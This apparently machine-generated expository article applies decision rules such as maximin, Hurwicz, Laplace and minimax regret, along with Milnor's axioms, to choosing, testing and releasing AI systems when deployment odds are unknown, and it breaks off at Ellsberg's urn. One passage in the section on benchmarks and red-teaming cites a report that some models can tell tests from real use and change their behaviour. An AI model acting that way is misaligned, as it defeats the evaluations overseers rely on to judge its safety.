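# Maximin and other decision rules for choosing and testing AI systems when the odds of deployment conditions are unknown

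## Choosing an AI system without knowing the odds

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends partly on facts the chooser does not know. In the textbook case, the chooser assigns a probability to each possible state of affairs, weights each option's results by those probabilities, and takes the option with the highest average. A large branch of the theory deals with a harder case, in which the chooser can list the possible states of affairs but has no credible probabilities for them. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for this case. The best known is maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

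Organisations that build, buy or license AI systems often don't know the odds of the conditions those systems will meet in use. A company picking a system to answer its customers knows how the system did on test questions, but not who will write to it next year, what they will ask, or how many will try to trick it. A *deployment condition* is a full description of the circumstances, outside the chooser's control, that a system may meet in use. The *state set* is the list of deployment conditions that the chooser treats as possible.

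### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

The usual starting point is Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which reserves the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People can measure a risk by calculation or by counting past cases. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. Nobody can calculate the chance that a given building will burn, but an insurer can estimate it by counting fires in the records of many buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works faces uncertainty. He can make an estimate, and may even feel fairly sure of it, but his situation is so unlike any other that he has no similar cases to count.

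Knight cared about this distinction because a business can eliminate measurable uncertainty. A nearly constant share of champagne bottles burst in the cellar, so the producer books the breakage as a cost, like wages. Insurance turns fire losses into a similar regular cost by pooling many owners. A business can't do this with an estimate about a one-off venture, because there are no similar cases to pool it with.

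Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. No case is absolutely unique, and anyone with a loose enough standard of similarity can find past cases to count. One could, for example, work out the share of past factory extensions that paid off, but Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on that figure. A buyer of an AI system is in a similar position. The buyer can calculate the share of earlier software projects that went well, but that figure is little help in predicting how a particular system will perform in a particular office.

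John Maynard Keynes reached a similar position and treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he held that roulette was not uncertain at all in his sense, life expectancy was only slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. Of these he wrote: "We simply do not know." His doubts about assigning numbers to probabilities went back to his earlier *Treatise on Probability*. Zappia, in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, emphasizes the treatise's idea that probabilities often have no numerical value.

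Both men also noticed that people still act, and do so as if they knew the odds. Keynes thought that practical people, because they have to decide, behave as though they had multiplied each advantage by its probability and added up the results. Knight observed that a person facing a single case expresses his opinion as a probability and feels about it as he would about any other odds. Whether this is a mistake is still in dispute.

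Many economists now call Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty *ambiguity*. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) take this usage from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work. "Deep uncertainty" and "Knightian uncertainty" mean the same thing. Risk is uncertainty in which each condition has a known or agreed probability, while ambiguity is uncertainty in which no single probability distribution over the conditions is warranted.

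A chooser facing ambiguity is still assumed to have a complete list of conditions. A chooser facing *ignorance* of the possible outcomes themselves is worse off, and may leave a condition off the list because nobody thought of it, or fail to see what an option could lead to. Knight mentioned this almost as an afterthought, in a remark about occurrences so unexpected that it would be odd to call them errors of judgment. Suppose an office has prepared for ordinary customers, strange customers and fraudsters, and then the supplier withdraws the system at a month's notice. The office did not misjudge the odds of a withdrawal, because withdrawal was never on its list.

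Terminology varies in the literature. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, use "uncertainty" for this last situation and "ambiguity" for cases where the missing probabilities are knowable in principle. They say the standard theory of maximising expected utility (the probability-weighted average described above) applies only to "small-world" problems, where the states and consequences are laid out in advance. They argue that researchers often turn "large-world" problems into small ones to have something to measure. This criticism applies to any method that works from a table, including all the rules for ambiguity, because no rule can account for a column missing from the table.

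### Why the odds are missing

Deployment conditions are harder to measure than the risk of fire, even though a developer can run a system a million times before release, because those runs cover only the conditions the developer could reproduce. New users bring purposes that nobody sampled, and the data change as prices, laws or slang change. A new system also has no track record, and by the time it has one, the supplier may have replaced it with another version. Attackers are hard to predict even with good records, because they adapt. Last year's fraud rate reflects the attacks that were profitable then, against the old process.

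Dominitz and Manski study a problem in survey research that has the same shape, and their arithmetic carries over. Some people answer a survey and some do not. Drawing a bigger sample gives a more exact figure for the people who answer and no information about those who don't. Econometricians call this an identification problem, meaning one that does not shrink as the sample grows. Put a system in place of the survey. Let $s$ be the share of real use that resembles the tests, $f$ the failure rate in that part and $u$ the failure rate in the rest. The overall failure rate is

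$$s f + (1-s)\,u .$$

Let $s$ be the share of use that resembles the tests, $f$ the system's failure rate in that share, and $u$ its failure rate in the rest. The tests measure only $f$. If nothing is known about $u$, it can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the overall failure rate is between $sf$ and $sf + (1-s)$. In a hypothetical case where 80% of use resembles the tests and the system fails in 1% of that use, the overall failure rate is between 0.8% and 20.8%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would estimate the 1% more precisely, but the range would still be 20 percentage points wide.

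Data from the kinds of requests that the tests missed can narrow the range. So can an assumption, for example that the system fails no more than five times as often on unfamiliar requests as on familiar ones, which would lower the top of the range to 1.8%. That figure depends heavily on the assumption, and somebody has to defend the assumption. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. The most common assumption in survey work is that the people who did not answer resemble those who did, and Dominitz and Manski regard its routine use as false certainty. Anyone who reads a test score as a forecast of performance in use similarly assumes that the untested requests resemble the tested ones. The calculation above also took the 80% as known, so it understates the uncertainty.

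Pooling risk also works less well for AI systems. An insurer can average losses from fires in different towns because those fires are mostly separate events. A thousand copies of one AI system share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others the same day.

### Options, payoffs and dominance

Decision theorists compare rules for such choices by putting the problem in a table. Each row is an *option* and each column is a condition. Each cell holds a *payoff*, a number for how good the result is if that option is chosen and that condition occurs.

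In a deliberately small example, an organisation handles requests from the public, such as refunds, changes of address and complaints, and must choose among three ways of doing it. Option K keeps the present process, in which staff do the work. Option B is a cautious AI system that answers routine requests and passes everything else to staff. Option C is a powerful AI system with access to the accounts that settles requests by itself. The organisation treats three conditions as possible. In ordinary use, the requests look like last year's. In shifted use, new groups of people write in about new things. Under attack, many messages come from people who want refunds they are not owed or records they have no right to see.

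| Option | Ordinary use | Shifted use | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (keep the present process) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B (cautious AI system) | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| C (powerful AI system) | 100 | 60 | −10 |

The numbers are invented, and a real organisation would have to debate each one, starting with how to weigh faster replies for most people against a stranger reading someone's file. Decision theory can't settle that debate, because its payoffs represent whatever the chooser values. Dominitz and Manski note that these payoffs are taken as given even if an observer finds them unethical. The table also leaves out two effects. Real staff would do worse under attack than on a quiet day, and the choice of system may affect which condition occurs, because a system that can pay out money is a more tempting target than one that can't.

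The first step with such a table is to look for options that nobody should take. Write $w(a,s)$ for the payoff of option $a$ in condition $s$. Option $d$ *weakly dominates* option $a$ if $w(d,s) \ge w(a,s)$ in every condition and $w(d,s) > w(a,s)$ in at least one. Choosing $d$ over $a$ cannot lower the payoff, whatever the odds, and may raise it. Dominance is very attractive under ambiguity because applying it requires no probabilities. Nearly all researchers agree that a chooser should strike out dominated options, at least where finding them takes no effort or money.

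No system in the table can be struck out, because each one beats each of the others in at least one condition. B beats K by 40 points in ordinary use and by 20 in shifted use, but loses to it by 10 under attack. C beats B by 30 points in ordinary use and by 10 in shifted use, but loses to it by 30 under attack. The same pattern holds between C and K, with wider gaps. The ranking under attack is the reverse of the ranking in the other two columns.

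It is unusual for one option to be best under all conditions. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that cases where one decision rule is best whatever the truth are "rare and uninteresting". The same is likely to be true of choices between AI systems, because an option that is worse everywhere seldom reaches the final decision, and the features that make a system more useful, such as access to accounts and freedom to act, are often the ones that an attacker wants to exploit. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the difficult part of choosing under uncertainty is choosing among the options that remain after dominated options are ruled out.

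Dominance is also sensitive to small changes in the table. If engineers raised B's payoff under attack from 20 to 30, B would weakly dominate K, which would eliminate the present process but leave the choice between B and C open. If they deleted the attack column because nobody has attacked the organisation so far, C would dominate both B and K. C would then appear to be the best choice whatever the odds, but only because the column was deleted. Dominitz and Manski describe the general form of this error, in which a chooser who considers too few possible states classes some options as dominated when they are not.

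### Choosing, testing and releasing

An organisation in this position makes three decisions, and settling one may not settle the others. It chooses among K, B and C. It decides how to test them, including which columns of the table to spend money on. It also decides whether to release the chosen system, to whom and with what limits.

Two kinds of test are common. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. *Red-teaming* is a deliberate search, by people or machines, for inputs or conditions that make a system fail.

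The organisation could learn a good deal about the first column of its table from a benchmark built from last year's requests, but little about the third, where red-teaming is the natural tool. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes that report's warning about an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on the same report, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Surveys and fire insurance do not have this problem. Such a model may behave differently in real use even when the requests look just like the tests, so the calculation with $s$ and $f$ no longer has even one firm number.

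Choosing a system means ranking the options against each other, whereas many release procedures test whether one proposed system is acceptable. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes the checks before a high-stakes release as gates, where failing one critical check is enough to block a system, however well it did on the rest. The people who judge acceptability often compare a new system with the one now in use, which is K in the running example. A gate requiring a new system to do at least as well as K in every condition would block both candidates, B by 10 points and C by 40. An organisation could therefore pick B as the best of the three under some sensible rule, find that its own release procedure forbids B, and have to decide whether the rule or the procedure was wrong.

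Release can also be partial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late (2026)* compares three options for a firm adopting AI: deploying at once, running a pilot, and waiting. If the uncertain quantity in the paper's model becomes more spread out while its average stays the same, the value of deploying at once does not change, because it depends only on the average. The values of piloting and waiting rise or stay the same, because a firm that has not yet committed can take the good outcomes and reject the bad ones. Greater uncertainty may therefore lead a firm to experiment more, rather than only slow it down.

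That result assumes a probability distribution, so strictly it applies only to decisions under risk, but the reasoning behind it also works without one. If the organisation learns which condition it faces and can still withdraw the system, it does at least as well in every column as it would without the right to withdraw, leaving aside the costs of the delay and the pilot. The pilot may not reveal the condition, however. A three-month pilot of C with small refunds would show a lot about ordinary use and something about shifted use, but a patient fraudster has good reason to wait until the organisation removes the limits.

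## Four rules and where they disagree

No option in the running table dominates another, so the organisation needs a further rule to choose among K, B and C. Decision theorists have never agreed on one. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on the maximin rule, Sniedovich remarks that a table this small looks as if it should have an agreed solution. It would have one if the chooser knew which condition was coming.

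Each of the four main rules reduces an option's row to a single score and picks the option with the best score. The table below repeats the payoffs and adds the figures used to calculate the scores.

| Option | Ordinary use | Shifted use | Attack | Worst | Best | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (present process) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| B (cautious AI system) | 70 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 46.7 | 30 |
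| C (powerful AI system) | 100 | 60 | −10 | −10 | 100 | 50 | 40 |

Maximin picks K, which has the highest worst-case payoff. The Laplace rule picks C, which has the highest average payoff. Minimax regret picks B, which has the lowest maximum regret (the last column, explained below). The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of each system's worst and best payoffs, and can pick any of the three depending on the weights. Managers who agree on every number in the table could therefore still choose different systems if they use different rules.

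### Maximin and leximin

Abraham Wald, a mathematician, brought maximin into statistics in the 1940s. In the notation used earlier, where $w(a,s)$ is the payoff of option $a$ in condition $s$, the rule chooses the option that attains

$$\max_a \min_s w(a,s).$$

Decision theorists call the inner minimum the option's *security level* because the option yields at least that much in every listed condition. The security levels here are 30, 20 and −10, so maximin picks K. People who count losses instead of payoffs call the same rule minimax.

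Maximin ignores any payoff above an option's minimum. If C's payoff in ordinary use rose from 100 to a million, maximin would still pick K. It would also still pick K if engineers raised B's payoff under attack from 20 to 29.9. Luce and Raiffa (1957) report a similar objection in *Games and Decisions*, using a smaller table. One option yields 0 or 100 depending on the condition, and the other yields 1 either way. Maximin picks the second, and would still pick it if the 1 shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. Luce and Raiffa call the rule extremely conservative but do not think the objection refutes it, and they allow that some situations call for conservatism. John Rawls and John Harsanyi later argued over whether designing a just society is one of them.

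The rule also has nothing to say about options with equal security levels. Suppose engineers do raise B's payoff under attack to 30. K and B now tie, although B weakly dominates K. A variant called *leximin* breaks such ties. It sorts each option's payoffs from lowest to highest, $w_{(1)}(a) \le w_{(2)}(a) \le \dots$, and prefers $a$ to $b$ if

$$w_{(k)}(a) > w_{(k)}(b) \quad \text{at the first place } k \text{ where the two lists differ.}$$

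K's scores are 30, 30, 30 and the improved B's are 30, 50, 70. The lowest scores are tied and B's second-lowest is higher, so leximin picks B. In the original table, no two systems have the same worst score, so leximin picks K, as maximin does. The difference between the two rules matters most when every system fails equally badly in one of the listed conditions, since maximin then ranks them all equally.

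### The Hurwicz rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz thought it odd to look only at the worst case. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces his rule to a three-page note of February 1951. A chooser fixes a number $h$ between 0 and 1, the weight on the best payoff, and gives each option the score

$$h \max_s w(a,s) + (1-h)\min_s w(a,s).$$

With $h=0$ the rule is maximin, and with $h=1$ it considers only the best case. (Luce and Raiffa put their weight on the worst payoff, so it equals $1-h$.) K scores 30 whatever $h$ is, B scores $20+50h$, and C scores $-10+110h$. The rule therefore picks K when $h$ is below 0.2, B when it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and C when it is above 0.5.

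The choice then depends on $h$, which the table does not determine. Luce and Raiffa suggest that choosers find their own value from an easier problem. For example, an organisation could ask what sure payoff would be as good as a system with a payoff of 0 in one condition and 100 in the other. An organisation that answers 30 has $h=0.3$ and, if it is consistent, should buy B. This $h$ is an attitude that stays the same from one problem to the next, not the probability that things will go well. An organisation with evidence about that probability would have to use the evidence in some other way.

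Payoffs between the best and the worst have no effect on the Hurwicz score. If C's payoff in shifted use fell from 60 to −10, C would do badly in two conditions out of three, but its score would stay the same. Luce and Raiffa give an extreme example with a hundred conditions. One option yields 0 in the first condition and 1 in the other 99, while its rival yields 1 in the first and 0 in the rest. Both score $h$. Critics find the first option obviously better. Hurwicz's defence is that this judgment assumes the true condition is more likely to be among the 99 than to be the first, and a completely ignorant chooser has no basis for assuming that. The number of conditions may reflect only how finely somebody chose to describe one part of the world.

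### The Laplace rule

The Laplace rule takes the critics' side on this. It counts every listed condition as equally likely, so with $n$ conditions an option's score is its plain average,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} w(a,s).$$

The rule rests on the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Jacob Bernoulli (died 1705). If nothing favours one possibility over another, the chooser should treat them as equally probable. In the running table the averages are 30, 46.7 and 50, so C wins narrowly.

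Suppose a security officer splits the attack column into two, one for fraudulent refund claims and one for attempts to get at other people's records, and each option has the same payoff in both as it had in the old column. The averages become 30 for K, 40 for B and 35 for C, so the Laplace rule switches from C to B. The split has raised the weight on attack from a third to a half, though nobody has learned anything about how often attacks happen. If the other two conditions stay equally likely, C wins when attack has less than 40% of the weight and K wins when it has more than 75%. Listing seven kinds of attack would therefore make the rule choose K. If a sales manager responded to the officer's two-way split by dividing ordinary use into weekdays and weekends, the rule would choose C again.

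Luce and Raiffa make the same point with an organism that either stays still or moves, where "moves" could also be split into "moves left" and "moves right". They also give the usual reply, that conditions feel equally likely under only some descriptions, and the chooser should use one of those. They find this reply weak unless someone explains how to tell that conditions are equally likely. It seems weaker still for AI systems, because people who write lists of threats tend to go into most detail about what worries them most.

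### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as an improvement on maximin. The *regret* of an option in a condition is the best payoff available in that condition minus the payoff of the option itself, and the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_s \Big[\max_b w(b,s) - w(a,s)\Big].$$

The best payoffs in the three columns are 100, 60 and 30. Subtracting each option's payoffs from these gives the regrets.

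| Option | Ordinary use | Shifted use | Attack | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B is not the best option in any condition, but it is never far from the best, so minimax regret picks it. K has the largest regret because it scores 70 points below the best option in ordinary use.

Luce and Raiffa use the example of a bonus to explain the appeal of regret. If the chooser receives ten dollars whenever a certain condition occurs, whatever they chose, the payment gives them no reason to choose differently. Maximin fails this test on the running table. Suppose an insurer pays the organisation 40 points after any attack, regardless of which option it uses. The attack column becomes 70, 60 and 30, the security levels become 30, 50 and 30, and maximin's choice changes from K to B. The regrets do not change, because every payoff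 in the attack column, including the best, rises by the same amount.

Minimax regret is sensitive to which options are on offer. Adding option D, a system with no safeguards that pays 120 in ordinary use, 0 in shifted use and −60 under attack, raises the best payoff in ordinary use to 120. B's largest regret then rises from 30 to 50 and K's from 70 to 90. C's stays at 40 because it occurs under attack, where D does not raise the best payoff. D's own largest regret is 90. The rule therefore picks C instead of B, even though it rejects D. A supplier who wanted to sell C could exploit this by also entering D in the tender. Removing options can have similar effects. Without D, B and C would tie at 30 if the organisation could no longer keep the present process.

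The statistician Herman Chernoff, whom Luce and Raiffa quote at length, considered this a very serious fault. His two smaller complaints were that the subtraction assumes a drop from 5 to 3 is as bad as a drop from 11 to 9, which nobody had shown, and that a tiny advantage in one condition can outweigh a considerable one in another, much as with maximin.

Luce and Raiffa show that minimax regret can produce a cycle when options are compared only two at a time to keep third options from interfering. With payoffs (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10), the first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

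### Milnor's axioms

Each rule so far has failed a test that another rule passed. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) started from the tests and asked which of them a single rule can pass together. The version he published in 1954 has ten tests, stated as axioms.

On a finite table, all four rules satisfy six of the ten axioms. A rule must rank all the options consistently. The labels of options and conditions must not affect the ranking. An option that beats another in every condition must rank higher. Small changes in payoffs must not abruptly reverse a strict ranking. Rescaling the whole table, such as from dollars to cents, must not change the ranking. Adding a new option must not change the ranking of the old ones unless the new option beats all of them in some condition. The rules differ in which of the other four axioms they satisfy.

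| Axiom | Maximin | Hurwicz ($h>0$) | Laplace | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction: adding any option leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | keeps | keeps | keeps | breaks |
| Column linearity: adding the same amount to every payoff in one condition leaves the ranking unchanged | breaks | breaks | keeps | keeps |
| Column duplication: listing a condition twice leaves the ranking unchanged | keeps | keeps | breaks | keeps |
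| Convexity: an even mix of two equally good options is at least as good as either | keeps | breaks | keeps | keeps |

The running table already shows most of the breaches: option D breaks row adjunction, the insurer's payment breaks column linearity for maximin, and the split attack column breaks column duplication. Luce and Raiffa give an example in which the Hurwicz rule breaks convexity. Two options have payoffs (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and with $h=3/4$ both have a Hurwicz score of 3/4. A fair coin toss between them has expected payoffs of (½, ½, 0) and scores only 3/8. The rule therefore ranks the toss below both options, even though the toss always leads to one of them.

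No rule keeps all ten axioms, and the reason takes only a few lines. Suppose there are two conditions, and compare an option with another that pays 1 more in one condition and 1 less in the other. Column linearity says that only the differences matter, and by symmetry neither condition counts for more, so the two options are equally good. Now list the losing condition twice. By column duplication it is still neutral to gain 1 in one condition and lose 1 in each of two others. Start from an option that pays (0, 0, 0) and take three neutral steps of this kind, gaining in a different condition each time:

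$$(0,0,0) \to (1,-1,-1) \to (0,0,-2) \to (-1,-1,-1).$$

By row adjunction, we can put all four options in one table without changing these comparisons, and consistency then makes the last option as good as the first. But the last option is worse in every condition, so this contradicts dominance. A consistent ranking that treats the conditions alike and respects dominance therefore cannot satisfy row adjunction, column linearity and column duplication together. Minimax regret violates row adjunction, maximin and Hurwicz violate column linearity, and Laplace violates column duplication.

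The choice of rule then depends on which breach does the least damage in the particular problem. An organisation should be wary of Laplace if its list of conditions is fairly arbitrary, and of minimax regret if its list of options comes from suppliers with a stake in the choice. Maximin may mislead when payoffs include large amounts that depend on the condition and hardly at all on the choice. For instance, every option might lose 100 points in a bad recession for reasons unrelated to AI, and maximin would then rank the options only by how they do in that recession.

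Leximin does not solve the problem. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) compares several rules with a list of axioms adapted largely from Milnor's, and notes that leximin violates both column duplication and continuity. Options that score (0, 10) and (10, 0) across two conditions tie under leximin. If the first condition is listed twice, the scores become (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0), and leximin prefers the second option.

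Mosquera and colleagues also show that maximin does worse when there are infinitely many conditions, because it can then accept an option that another option beats in every condition. Suppose attacks come in strengths 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, and that against strength $n$ one option yields $1/n$ and another yields $2/n$. Both payoffs approach 0 as $n$ grows, so both options have a security level of 0 and maximin is indifferent between them. Mosquera and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, because in their view cautious choice aims to avoid disasters, not to find the best option.

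Some later researchers have looked for the weakest principles that still single out one rule. Milnor's sixth shared axiom, about new options, is a mild form of row adjunction. Adding D does not violate it, because D beats every other option in ordinary use. Jörg Stoye's axiomatic work on minimax regret builds on a similarly mild condition. A defender of minimax regret can then say that a new option changes how the others rank only when it raises the best result the chooser could have had.

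A chooser who can't settle on one rule can let several vote on each pair of options. This works on the running table, where maximin and minimax regret both rank B above C, Laplace and minimax regret both rank B above K, and B wins both contests. Luce and Raiffa warn that voting can fail to produce a winner. In their example, the options have payoffs of (2, 12, −3), (5, 5, −1) and (0, 10, −2), and the voters are maximin, Laplace and a Hurwicz rule with $h=1/4$. The first option beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each by two votes to one.

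### Why complete ignorance leaves only the extremes

Hurwicz cared less about his formula than about the general claim that a completely ignorant chooser should look only at the best and worst payoffs. He gave a first proof in 1951, and he and Kenneth Arrow later produced a cleaner version. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* simplifies the proof further, using four assumptions. Preferences must be consistent. An option that is at least as good in every condition must rank at least as high, and one that is better in every condition must rank higher. It must not matter which condition carries which payoff. And if each option being compared has the same payoff in two conditions, merging those conditions must not matter either.

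These conditions look harmless, but together they make C's payoff of 60 in shifted use irrelevant. A worse version of C would pay (100, −10, −10), and a better version would pay (100, 100, −10). Under the third of these conditions, we can reorder the worse version's payoffs as (−10, −10, 100). Each version now has equal payoffs in the first two deployment conditions, so we can merge those two. That leaves (−10, 100) for the worse version and (100, −10) for the better one. These are the same payoffs in a different order, so the two versions are equally good. The real C, with its 60, lies between them, so it is as good as both.

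The argument allows maximin, the Hurwicz rule, and any other formula that uses only the two extremes. It excludes Laplace, which depends on the number of columns, and minimax regret, which depends on the other options available. Awkwardly, the four conditions also rank the two versions of C as equals, even though the better version weakly dominates the worse one, doing better in shifted use and equally well elsewhere. Nearly everyone would reject the worse version. A chooser who insists on strictly preferring weakly dominant options must drop one of the four conditions, most naturally the one about merging. Dropping it means accepting that the way the organisation has divided up the deployment conditions carries some information. That is probably true of any list that people have thought about, which suggests that complete ignorance is rarer in practice than in the theorems.

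### Dividing the traffic between two systems

So far the organisation has had to pick one option for all its requests, but it could also send some to staff and the rest to a system. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski (2022) works out what minimax regret recommends when requests can be split between two options.

Take K and C only, and let $\delta$ be the share of requests that goes to C. In ordinary use, each request that stays with staff gives up the 70-point advantage of C, so regret is $70(1-\delta)$. In shifted use it is $30(1-\delta)$, which is always smaller. Under attack, each request that goes to C gives up 40 points, so regret is $40\delta$. Raising $\delta$ lowers the regret in ordinary use and raises it under attack, and the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

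$$70(1-\delta)=40\delta, \qquad \delta=\frac{70}{110}\approx 0.64 .$$

The largest regret is then about 25.5, compared with 40 if everything goes to C and 70 if everything goes to staff. In general, if $M_C$ is the most that C can beat K by and $M_K$ is the most that K can beat C by, C's share is $M_C/(M_C+M_K)$ and the largest regret is $M_C M_K/(M_C+M_K)$. If each option is better under some conditions, both shares are positive, so under ambiguity minimax regret always divides the requests between them.

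If B is an option again, the same reasoning leads to sending two thirds of the requests to B, one third to C and none to staff. The largest regret is then 20, compared with 30 if every request goes to B.

Maximin usually doesn't divide requests between options. Attack is the worst condition for any mixture of staff and C, and each request moved from staff to C lowers the payoff under attack, so maximin leaves every request with K. It divides requests only when the options do worst in different conditions. In Manski's example, one option has payoffs of 1 and 0 in two conditions, and the other has payoffs of 0 and 1. Giving half to each guarantees ½, while either option alone guarantees only 0. The Laplace rule gains nothing from dividing, because a mixture's average payoff can't exceed that of its better option.

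Dividing the operation between K and C gives a regret of 25.5 under attack. If the organisation instead tosses a weighted coin and commits wholly to K or C, the calculation is the same, but 25.5 is only the average regret under attack. If the coin comes up C, the actual regret is 40.

Dividing requests also depends on payoffs being proportional to the share of requests, an assumption that will often fail for AI systems. If C has access to the full set of accounts, one successful break-in may do as much damage when C handles 64% of the traffic as when it handles 100%. An attacker who can choose the channel will write to C. If any use of C brings the full 40 points of regret under attack, no division reduces the largest regret below 40.

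### What the rules do with test results

An organisation that runs a trial before deciding is choosing a plan to adopt the system after some results and keep its present process after others. A rule for ambiguity can rank plans as it ranks options, by the payoff each plan would produce in each condition, averaged over the possible trial results.

Suppose the present process settles 60% of requests correctly, and that this figure is certain. A new system settles some fraction $\theta$ correctly, and nothing is known about $\theta$ except that it lies between 0 and 1. Each value of $\theta$ is now a condition. If $p(\theta)$ is the chance that the trial leads the organisation to adopt the system, the plan's expected success rate is

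$$0.6 + (\theta - 0.6)\,p(\theta).$$

A plan that never adopts the system has $p(\theta)=0$ and guarantees 0.6. Any plan that adopts it after some possible trial result does a little worse than 0.6 for some $\theta$ below 0.6, because a bad system can always do well in a trial by chance. The minimum for such a plan is therefore below 0.6, so maximin rejects it, however long the trial is and however well the system does.

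Maximin can rule out a plan because of a very small loss in the worst condition. Suppose a trial has ten requests and the plan is to adopt the system only if it gets all ten right. Maximin ranks this plan below never adopting, even though the plan lowers the success rate by only about 0.013 percentage points in the worst condition and raises it by 40 percentage points in the best.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove a general version in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* and trace the complaint back to Savage in 1951. Keeping the status quo regardless of the data is a maximin plan whenever the status quo has its lowest payoff in some condition where the new option is no better. A status quo with a fixed, known payoff meets this requirement if the new option might be no improvement. If both options could be arbitrarily bad, every plan typically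 has the same minimum, so maximin offers no guidance. Trial results can affect a maximin choice only if there is some condition in which the present process does very badly and the new system would do better. A firm that assumes its staff perform equally well in all conditions has ruled out such a condition.

Under minimax regret, the trial result does affect the choice, because regret includes the loss from rejecting a good system. Never adopting has a regret of 0.4 if the new system is perfect. Adopting after at least seven successes out of ten can lead to adopting a worse system or rejecting a better one, but mostly when $\theta$ is near 0.6 and the difference in performance is small. The largest regret under this plan is about 0.036, less than a tenth of the regret from never adopting. A longer trial would allow a plan with an even smaller maximum regret.

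That calculation assumed the trial measures the success rate the organisation will actually get. Often it doesn't, and in those cases Montiel Olea and colleagues find problems with minimax regret too. Their main example is a government considering a policy based on results from other countries. The equivalent here is an organisation considering a system based on a pilot in another office. The pilot estimates, with standard error $\sigma$, how much the new system improves on that office's present process. The improvement in the organisation's own office may differ from the improvement in the pilot office by up to $g$ in either direction. Their model assumes normally distributed errors.

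If $g$ is less than about $1.25\sigma$, the only best plan under minimax regret is to adopt the new system if the pilot shows an improvement and not otherwise. If $g$ is larger, plans with a simple cut-off are no longer best. Infinitely many plans tie for the smallest maximum regret, and they all divide the requests between the two systems after at least some pilot results. One gives the new system no requests after a clearly bad pilot, all of them after a clearly good one, and a share that rises linearly in between. Another always divides the requests, though it sends almost all of them to the new system after an excellent pilot. Two organisations could therefore both follow minimax regret, see the same pilot result, and send different shares of their requests to the new system. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest breaking the tie with the linear plan because it divides the requests least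 often among the known solutions.

Dominance can't narrow the choice either. They prove that when the data leave open whether the new option is better, no plan dominates any other, even an eccentric one. A more precise pilot makes the multiplicity more likely, because it shrinks $\sigma$ without changing $g$.

A test can also be of unknown quality, as is often the case for anyone reading a supplier's evaluation. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) consider someone who starts with even odds on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a system is safe to release, and sees one test result pointing to yes. The test could be perfect, worthless or anything in between. Under maximin, the person treats it as worthless and stays at 50%. Under minimax regret, the person chooses a belief $a$ that the answer is yes to minimize the largest possible regret, measured as the squared difference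 between $a$ and the belief of someone who knows the test's quality. That informed belief is 1 if the test is perfect and ½ if it is worthless, so the regrets at these extremes are $(1-a)^2$ and $(a-\tfrac12)^2$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $a=3/4$.

With more results, the regret minimiser eventually reaches the truth, provided the test carries some information and its unknown quality stays fixed. The remaining error after $n$ results shrinks roughly like $e^{-c\sqrt{n}}$, for some constant $c$, whereas the error of someone who knew the test's quality would shrink exponentially in $n$. In large samples the regret minimiser always draws a weaker conclusion than the evidence supports, because the test might have been almost worthless.

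## Rules for a set of probabilities

The four rules in the last section ignore anything the organisation knows about the odds, and it usually knows something. A manager who can't say how likely an attack is may still be confident that the chance is above 1 in 20 and below 2 in 3. A *set of probabilities* represents this partial knowledge by including every distribution over the conditions that is consistent with the evidence. Philosophers call it a credal set. It can range from a single distribution, which is the case of risk, to every possible distribution, which is the case of complete ignorance.

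### Ellsberg's urn

Much of the interest in such sets goes back to a thought experiment in Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. The player chooses a bet on the colour of a ball, then draws it.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
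| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

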